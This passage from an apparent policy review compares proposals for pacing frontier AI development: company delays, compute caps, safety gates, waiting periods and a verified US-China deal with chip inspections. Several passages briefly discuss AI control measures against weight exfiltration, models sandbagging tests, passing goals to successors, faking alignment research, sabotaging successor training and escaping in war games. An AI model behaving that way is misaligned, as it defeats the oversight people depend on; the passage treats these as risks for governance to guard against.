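Anthropic's measures are closer to Plan C because no incident forced them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model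 in research to improve later ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is much less impressed by the pretraining delay than by the waiting period. In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

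The pretraining delay does so little because Anthropic's staff and models spend the six weeks finding better methods. When training starts, Anthropic uses them to recover most of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that it can cause a sudden jump once training resumes. A rival could also steal the improvements before their owner has used them. A waiting period has more effect because it keeps the newest model out of the research.

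Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose sales, and perhaps its place at the frontier, if a model arrives six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. The delay could also be worthwhile for security alone, since better-protected weights are harder to steal no matter when training begins. But it falls well short of Plan C as a way of slowing the frontier. The 14-day wait would come close to the one-month threshold only if Anthropic turned a two-week experiment into a lasting rule.

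Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and rivals adopt it to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

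Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices are badly inadequate. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the pace, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A general slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead. But only companies at or near the front can slow the frontier, so any useful proposal from inside the industry will probably come from someone with that conflict of interest.

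### From company promises to national rules

If a national law slows down every American company at once, none of them falls behind the others. How much they can slow down then depends on the country's lead over China, rather than one company's lead over its closest competitor. The government also doesn't need the leading company to volunteer.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting more than voluntary restraint. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was July's break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic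 countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because agreements between rivals to hold back products could violate competition law.

By the end of November Amodei had outlined a federal law. It would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones, and it would let the government block training, internal use or release when the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants the law to leave states free to go further in most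 areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

Embedded evaluators make promises about pace easier to check, but a company that lets them in voluntarily can later ask them to leave. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project proposals pointed out that this might happen just when an audit threatened to delay training. Another reader compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who have a legal right of access. That comparison is a good argument for requiring evaluators by law, even if every leading company already has some.

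Testing and access don't by themselves slow AI development. Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) therefore separates pacing from safety legislation. A government could make companies pass strict tests and then let them go as fast as they liked, or it could slow them down without telling them how to make their models safe. Leicht thinks technology optimists might prefer the second approach, because slower progress at the frontier gives defenders time to adapt and makes a harsh crackdown less likely. If politicians have no workable design when they become alarmed, Leicht expects them to use a crude one, such as closing one or two laboratories. Leicht wants three designs ready for a government to combine in sequence: input limits, safety gates and speed limits.

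### Input limits

An input limit reduces the resources that companies put into making AI more capable. Compute is the obvious input to limit because auditors can count chips, and companies can still earn money by using the remaining compute to serve customers. Even some people who dislike regulation may find this acceptable. Leicht mentions that Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to inference (running finished models).

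*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has the most concrete version. Each company would log who ran each job on its chips and how many chip-hours it used, then classify the jobs by whether they helped to advance capabilities. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. The company in their example uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. A cap would then reduce the research share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

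The easiest way to cheat is to call capabilities research something else. Safety experiments often make models more useful as well, so Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This closes the loophole but gives companies a reason to avoid valuable safety work with commercial benefits. A company could also train new models on the answers it produces for customers, so the disclosures list that part of customer service separately. Finally, it could hide chips from the auditors, who therefore need a complete inventory of its chips as well as an account of how the known ones are used.

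The AI Futures Project's August proposals deal with the labelling problem differently. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a published project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

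Having to publish might also discourage researchers from running safety experiments on a company's real production code, because they would have to reveal it, and experiments on something less realistic would teach them less. Lifland and colleagues would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details. They would also start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless if companies wasted or abused it, and raise the minimum to 25% once the system seemed to be producing safety research without much capabilities progress.

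A temporary pause is the simplest input limit and the first of the August proposals. The government would order companies to stop improving frontier models, including internal ones, and could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

The Substack essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax on research below the cap and a separate limit on any single training run. The cap is for dangers that might arrive suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for those that grow steadily as AI improves. The tax would also let a company go ahead with an especially valuable project if it paid the tax. It would work less well on a company that expected superintelligence to make it rich,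 since almost any tax it could afford would look small next to the expected profit.

### Safety gates

A safety gate requires a company to meet a safety standard before it continues. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training is one example. He wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a reasonable concern given how the government treated his company in June. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still thinks the government should have the power, because otherwise companies would weigh the risks of their own work.

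The last of the August options is the most ambitious gate. Several independent organisations would have employee-level access to each company, and each organisation would estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from the company's planned work over some future period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit. In Lifland and colleagues' illustration, takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers that chance to about 40% while America stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the limit comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

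A monthly limit of 1% per company allows a large total risk over a whole takeoff. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is about 42%. If regulation stretches the same takeoff to 30 months and the limit stays the same, the permitted risk rises to about 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as takeoff gets longer, or a slower takeoff could allow more danger than a faster one. Lifland and colleagues admit that even 1% is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

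Companies could cheat by influencing their assessors. Assessors who depended on good relations with a company might accept optimistic assumptions, and nobody could easily prove that an estimate of 0.9% should have been 3%. If a gate depends on a capability threshold, a company could also train its model to do badly on the test (sandbagging). Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research records.

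Governments could cheat too. An official who disliked a company could press the assessors to find its models dangerous, whereas a compute cap is the same for every company. Officials could still ignore a friendly company's violations of a cap, but that would be easier to expose.

### Speed limits

A speed limit allows only so much progress at a time. Amodei favours speed limits in the form of waiting periods, during which companies cannot use a significantly better model to improve later models. He suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The August proposals contain a stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

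The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI is improving. If better models double the speed of research every year, a 90-day-old model does research at about 84% of the speed of the newest one. If they double it every month, the 90-day-old model works at only one eighth of the speed. This calculation leaves out chips and human researchers, but it shows why a waiting period has little effect in ordinary times and a large one during a fast takeoff. People who doubt that such a takeoff will happen can accept the rule fairly easily, because they expect it to be only a small burden on companies.

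A long wait would also often give the public a new model before the company used it for its own research. People outside the company would have some time to find the model's faults, and an untested system would have less opportunity to sabotage the training of its successor.

The modelled delays are very uncertain, and they don't all measure the same event.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
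|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | In force throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
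| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

By these figures, Amodei's 60 to 90 days would just about meet *AI 2040*'s minimum for Plan C+, a two-month slowdown. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the estimate generous. Companies update their models often, and if the rule covered only major releases, they could keep improving their research tools through small updates.

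Another reader of the August proposals pointed out that it would be hard to tell when training ends. A company could declare a model finished, start the waiting period and keep adjusting the model for months. It could also use a competitor's model for the research, or give the work to its own public service and bring back the results. Auditors would have to watch for all of this, so they would need much the same compute records as for enforcing a cap. The same reader worried that powerful models would accumulate without real-world evidence about their alignment. Public release during the waiting period would reduce that problem, though it wouldn't show how a model behaves when doing AI research.

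### Caps or gates

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about which kind of rule should come first. Amodei favours stopping models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project wants caps on research compute, and recently published a post titled "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

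The August proposals contain a good argument for Amodei's side. A constant compute cap gains most of its extra time early, when models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help with the safety work. A safety gate could slow companies mainly at that later stage. It also rewards precautions that make no difference under a cap. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to a successor, working more slowly with the same model is a poor response. A gate could make the company withdraw the model until the problem is fixed.

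In August, Lifland and colleagues called a risk threshold their best guess at the ideal system, but thought it would need more preparation and be easier to do badly. Their later position differs mainly in giving those problems more weight. Nobody has yet shown that assessors can reliably quantify the risk of AI takeover, while auditors could begin counting chip-hours quite soon. Gates also tend to reward companies for keeping the next few months safe, which may neglect longer-term alignment research, and they account poorly for the harm if someone steals the model. The case for caps seems stronger for the first year or two of a pacing law.

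When a company fails a safety gate, officials have to stop it from training or using the dangerous model, which means checking that none of its chips are being used for either. The records needed for a cap therefore also help enforce a gate.

One compromise is to make the cap depend on a threshold. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and setting a limit for each. If a company exceeded a limit, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research into new applications or safety work. Companies would keep their freedom as long as the danger remained hypothetical. But officials would have to notice in time that a company had crossed the limit, and during a fast takeoff there might be only a few months between the first warning and a much more dangerous system.

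### Legal powers and timing

Lifland and colleagues say that the American government could order its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One reader disagreed because no statute mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs. The Supreme Court has refused to let the president use an emergency economic law for peacetime tariffs, and the Defense Production Act, another possible basis for such an order, is a tool for making factories produce more. The reader estimated that a new law and its detailed regulations would take four to six years. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated programming by then.

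Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the administration had already been giving orders to Anthropic and OpenAI without any new law. Both sides have a point, but about different rules. A frightened government could probably order a short pause and argue about its authority afterwards. Improvising a 70% inference minimum would be much harder, since someone has to define inference, train auditors and settle disputes. Voluntary compute disclosures would make this easier, because lawmakers could copy a system that companies had already tested.

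The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can roughly automate programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to start it immediately. Starting early sets a precedent and gives officials practice, but it may use up some of the national lead while AI is still comparatively safe. If the start is delayed, people may not agree that the time has come until it has passed. All the members supported an immediate trial of moderate pacing, and they most favoured a rule reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety. By December Lifland was recommending a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

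### Whether China would win

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that it would let China win the race. The AI Futures Project replies, as Kokotajlo does, that China would slow down too because it would have less American work to copy. Lifland and colleagues put America's direct lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. These estimates imply that, without new American work, China would close the gap at between one third and two thirds of its usual speed.

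A larger lead allows a longer slowdown. By the arithmetic used for companies, a one-year lead could lengthen a 12-month takeoff to 24 months, halving its average speed, while a six-month lead could lengthen it to only 18. Few governments would use the whole lead, which may be why Lifland's median takeoff under Plan C+ is about a year and a half.

The reply is stronger where American security is weak. If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead doesn't produce much of a lead. American companies could slow down, improve their security and end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability than they would have had by racing. This works only if they improve security during the delay, so a pacing law that ignored security would miss much of the benefit.

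There are also reasons to discount the one-year estimate. Chinese companies that could no longer copy the newest American methods would put more effort into finding their own, and nobody knows how well they would do. Some pacing rules could also make copying easier. A law that pushed companies to use 70% of their compute to serve customers would give Chinese companies more American output to distil, though from less advanced models. Export controls on chips, however, would help preserve the lead, and Amodei supports three bills meant to strengthen America's position against China.

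Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American intelligence would have to detect this early enough for companies to restart their research. The companies would then be racing with a small lead, probably using what they had learned during the slowdown to go very fast. A government unsure how close China had come would be tempted to abandon the slowdown early.

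Even if the estimate is right, a slowdown could last only about a year. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, and his second essay describes risks that the right choices could make "very small". Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead allows, because researchers aren't close to knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei also rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

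If alignment is nearly solved, Plan C+ might be enough without an international agreement. If it isn't, a national slowdown is mainly useful for giving governments time to negotiate one. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research early, partly to show China it was serious, and try very hard to reach an agreement. If China insisted on racing anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government looked for ways to slow China down. The United States would then have moved from Plan C+ to Plan B.

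## Coordinated pacing under a verified agreement

In coordinated pacing, rival states slow their AI development together but continue it, and each can check what the other is doing. Without these checks, they will soon suspect each other of cheating. If they stop development with no way to resume it, they have agreed to a halt.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A in *AI 2040*. The post *Total research transparency would be nice*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, treats it as arms control in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly, so neither has to worry that the other will race ahead while it is working on safety. The basic idea is old, and most of the debate is about details such as how to count chips and what happens if one side withdraws.

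### From the 2029 deal to superintelligence

In the scenario, the deal starts in 2029, when the American and Chinese governments publicly declare how many AI chips they have, where the chips are and how many more their factories are making. Each lets the other inspect the sites. Companies everywhere also pause new training runs. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, inspectors would probably enforce this by checking that data centres only run finished models. Daniel Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the pause lasts about six months, while both sides set up the verification equipment.

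Pausing first makes sense because a complete stop is easier to check than slow progress. During the pause, any training run that inspectors find is a violation. Once research resumes, they also have to determine what kind of training is going on and whether it exceeds the agreed limit.

Research resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train models and sell access to them, but must do so in monitored data centres. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people worldwide can use the resulting models. Most other major countries join within a year or two, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched, though Kokotajlo complains that many critics think the Consortium is a global regulator.

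In 2035 the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, at roughly the level of a top human expert in nearly every profession. The AI Futures Project chose this level because it expects such systems to be useful enough to transform the economy and still weak enough for people to control. Control here means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it has harmful goals. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to humans. Other teams keep attacking these defences to find weak points.

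Researchers first use the expert-level AIs to produce models they can trust not to fake alignment research, then put huge numbers of those models to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved, Kokotajlo would let the pause continue.

The scenario's handoff comes around 2040. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that humans still run day-to-day policy, but aligned AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use them to stage a coup. The move to superintelligence begins soon afterwards. Alexander says this timing mainly serves the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

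### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarises Plan A in four principles and ranks them roughly by importance. The most important is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. Progress would continue at about the pace of the past couple of decades.

Total research transparency comes next. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Companies wouldn't publish finished weights, because anyone who had them could remove a model's safeguards.

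Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditing, though some of his co-authors thought it would probably be enough. If auditors visit once a month, a company can do what it likes between visits, and a few officials might not recognise dangerous training that someone had labelled as alignment research. If the logs are public, a rival company can read them the same day, and it has the expertise to spot a problem and a reason to complain about it.

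The remaining principles are broad diffusion and reversibility. Diffusion means letting companies in several countries reach the frontier, so that no single company or government has the only powerful AI. It should mostly follow from slow progress and published methods. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports that the team expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Reversibility means that if the deal collapses, countries return roughly to where they were before it. Kokotajlo added this principle because the others create a danger, since a world that has spent years building data centres can race much faster than one that hasn't.

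### Counting chips and checking their work

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that verification usually starts with compute because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors can check how much compute there is, roughly where it is, and how a company divides it between training models and running them, but they can't measure researchers' ideas in the same way.

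New chips are the easiest to control. A handful of companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and a few factories in Taiwan, America and China make them. Both governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check that they comply. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer. The owners would then have to move their chips to licensed sites that the other country can inspect.

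Some of the verification needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. The high-tech alternative is for chips to report their own location.

Smuggling could make the chip count unreliable even if both governments were sincere. Kokotajlo worries that China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, and so couldn't prove to the United States that they weren't in a secret project. He therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

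Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, without reading business secrets or customers' messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device records when each piece of traffic passes and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the owner has to show that the work it declared would have produced that traffic.

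In the version described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, inspectors pick a random sample of the records, and the owner enters the originals into a sealed system. The system reveals only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The owner can't invent new records at this stage, because they wouldn't match the hashes. Sampling works well if cheating leaves traces in many records. If 1% of the records are false, a random check of 500 has a less than 1% chance of missing all the false ones. A single short violation would be much harder to catch.

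The equipment for these checks is separate from the chips, so neither country has to trust the other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says the same equipment could tell training from ordinary use and confirm that a data centre runs only approved models.

Nobody has this equipment ready to install in every large data centre. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years. Friedman points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work that hasn't started or isn't on track, including physical inspection and reliable reporting. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that the people working on it had mostly agreed on a minimum viable product but were still finalising papers on the overall design. Money is less of an obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit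 billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### The chips nobody finds

*AI 2040* mainly uses an estimate that about 1% of compute would stay hidden. Kokotajlo says roughly 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare, with the rest scattered among small companies and private machines. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden.

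The secret project in the scenario is smaller than either estimate of hidden chips would allow. The Chinese Communist Party builds it under a hydroelectric power station with about 500,000 smuggled chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. That is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. If one government somehow gathered every hidden chip, it would have 2 million by the main estimate or 3 million by Alexander's. About half the world's chips are used for AI research, so the hidden chips would still equal only 2% or 3% of those doing research elsewhere.

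Kokotajlo argues that this shouldn't be enough. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the big companies could do it in a few months with what they have now. Anyone who fears the secret project should therefore fear carrying on without a deal even more. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, the secret project will be slow.

This is a good argument for preferring the deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal is safe. Under Plan A, the open projects hold themselves back, so a secret project only has to beat the agreed ceiling, and it can read the published methods. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy estimates that a hidden project would take two years to match the leader's present capability, but this assumes that methods improve tenfold a year. If they improved by only 50% a year, a project with 1% of the leader's compute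 would need about eleven years. This is one reason Plan A tries to slow the discovery of new methods and get most of its progress from more chips.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The Consortium could also speed up if it suspected that one existed, though a faster Consortium would give the secret project more to copy. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team is still substantially uncertain about secret projects and that its members had different intuitions while writing.

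Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. The team estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which would be impossible to do secretly. The risk would grow if production of consumer hardware rose sharply, so the team suggests capping production or redesigning the chips if the total seemed likely to double.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

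Factories keep making AI chips throughout Plan A, which would leave a compute overhang if the deal broke down. In Kokotajlo's example, a company that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the chips built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. Each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, and would expect the other to retaliate by destroying its own.

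One way to arrange this is with a kill switch. New American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. A politician might reasonably worry that someone could hack the system. A cruder alternative is to build the new data centres where the other side can reach them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could seize the American site, though its operators would probably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be much less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on Northern Virginia, and suggests using both the kill switch and the foreign sites.

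Friedman thinks the plan treats host countries as convenient locations and ignores their sovereignty. Canadians might well object to hosting a rival power's most valuable targets. Kokotajlo replies that the hosts don't have to be Canada and Mongolia, and that many countries would want the role. Mongolia has no AI industry, and in return for its land it could ask for money, access to the data centres' records or even part ownership. That is plausible, but hosting would also give a country power, since it could seize the chips. Kokotajlo admits that arguments over who gets to destroy what could prevent a deal.

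A harder question is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Luisa Rodriguez raised a worry from the researcher Tom Davidson when she interviewed Kokotajlo. By the mid-2030s, AI might support much of the economy, so a government that destroyed its rival's chips would also wreck its own prosperity. China could cheat, betting that the United States wouldn't retaliate.

Kokotajlo says the cost is deliberate, because no government should destroy data centres over a tariff. A government would do so only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence. He concedes that there is a middle case, in which an American company might say it had found a safe path to superintelligence, other governments might half believe it, and nobody would dare act. He still thinks this would be better than the present situation, because people would have had years to examine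 the evidence.

As with MAIM, the threat works best when the danger is obvious, which may not be often. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the concern that a country could also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's did, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

Davidson suggests reversing the plan by letting methods improve while limiting the number of chips. If the deal collapsed, companies would need time to build data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new methods are more likely than extra chips to break existing alignment techniques. Extra chips could even help with safety, because if the safest design needed ten times as much compute, a world with fast-growing supplies could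 provide that within a year or two.

A commenter who had worked on *AI 2040* for months prefers something like Davidson's version, and thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips seems better for someone who expects the deal to collapse suddenly, and restricting methods for someone who expects it to last and worries about what researchers will discover in the meantime.

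### Why Washington and Beijing might agree

Kokotajlo thinks any one of Plan D's main dangers (loss of control, dictatorship and war) could be reason enough for American officials to want a deal. Even people who mainly want to beat China because it isn't a democracy should worry about a president or chief executive using AI to end democracy at home.

He thinks Chinese leaders probably have little interest in a deal at present, because they don't take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. They might change their minds after more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or if they concluded that America's advantage in chips would keep it ahead, since an enforced tie is attractive to the country that is losing. By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

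*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will feel it is losing. The essay puts America's AI lead at perhaps eight months and lists many industries where China is ahead, including batteries, drones and industrial robots. A confident, rising China may not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

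Friedman's stronger objection is that two governments can share a fear and still have no bargain that both would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it American methods and time to catch up, but these concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't fix this, because the problem is what each side gets. Chinese leaders might also understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

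The best answer to Friedman is that a deal only has to be better for each side than what that side expects from a race, even if winning would be better still. Whether it is depends on how dangerous each side's leaders think the race is. The United States could also keep some of its advantage under a deal. Kokotajlo says the country stays ahead in compute throughout the scenario.

Kokotajlo, like Lifland, would now start with restrictions at home, which would also give the United States some protection if takeoff began during the negotiations. He wants a relationship with China like the one the United States had with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when hundreds of officials worked together constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

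His team has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Players representing the US and China fairly often agreed to shut AI development down, but usually too late, for example after an AI had escaped. The games are weak evidence about real leaders, since the players know what the exercise is about, but they suggest that the timing of an agreement may be a bigger problem than whether the two countries would accept one.

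### How far diplomacy has got

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public letter. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

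The letter says that society may need the option to buy time, that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that they lack the means to slow down together. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign, since someone who opposes a slowdown today can still want the option. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

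The verification engineers are working on part of what the letter requests, but the diplomatic part has moved more slowly. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

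The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States and China are both members. But the proposal doesn't set a pace, and a general commitment to human control would be hard to enforce. Its most useful parts for coordinated pacing are disclosure and independent checks. If governments got used to reporting serious incidents and letting outsiders examine their companies' models, they could build on those practices when they wanted a limit. For now, neither the letter nor the Compact commits the United States or China to anything.

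### Disputes without a judge

Plan A has detailed arrangements for monitoring AI research and destroying data centres, but very little in between. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills on the job. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety tests that examine a model before release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts it too.

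*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes, and asks whether the intention is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally limit what the parties can fight about and give them a procedure for the rest, as the World Trade Organization does for trade. The critic doubts that the omission is an accident, because any procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

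A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had discussed how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that in the meantime transparency and the threat to compute would be significantly better than having neither. Kokotajlo adds that governments would have milder ways to pressure each other, such as tariffs.

The reply is reasonable if the alternative is a race, but the critic is probably right that the gap would make the deal harder to sign. A leader would accept a definite new vulnerability in exchange for protection from an uncertain danger. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections, outside mediation and notice periods for leaving. A simple default would also help, such as keeping a disputed technique banned until both regulators accept it. But this would give each country a veto over progress, which it could use to protect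 its own companies.

### Surveillance and state power

The same critic objects that the taps used for verification would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. By the critic's account, Plan A reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that store no customer data. Another 100 million would have a weaker privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. Full privacy would cover about a millionth of the permitted compute, in a world where people use AI to run businesses and political campaigns. The plan also bans new open-weight models, which anyone could download and run privately.

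Alexander replies that the chip rules are much like American rules for addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He accepts that the ban on open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. Publishing research is supposed to make up for that loss, but he fears that a government might adopt the ban and drop the publication.

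The comparison with medicines is a better answer to the complaint about chips than to the complaint about conversations, because a pharmacy inspector doesn't gain access to what patients say to their doctors. The hash-based systems could reduce this problem, since the inspecting country never receives the original data, but a government could still demand that data from companies on its own territory.

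The AI Futures Project replied to the critic that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with far more private compute. It added that surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies would control AI and the public would know less about it. A reader of the exchange thought that governments would always benefit more from the same deal without the privacy rules. Nothing in Plan A prevents them from agreeing to that. The threat to destroy compute wouldn't help enforce the privacy rules, so they would need their own enforcement, perhaps through courts and legislatures.

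### The risks of publishing research

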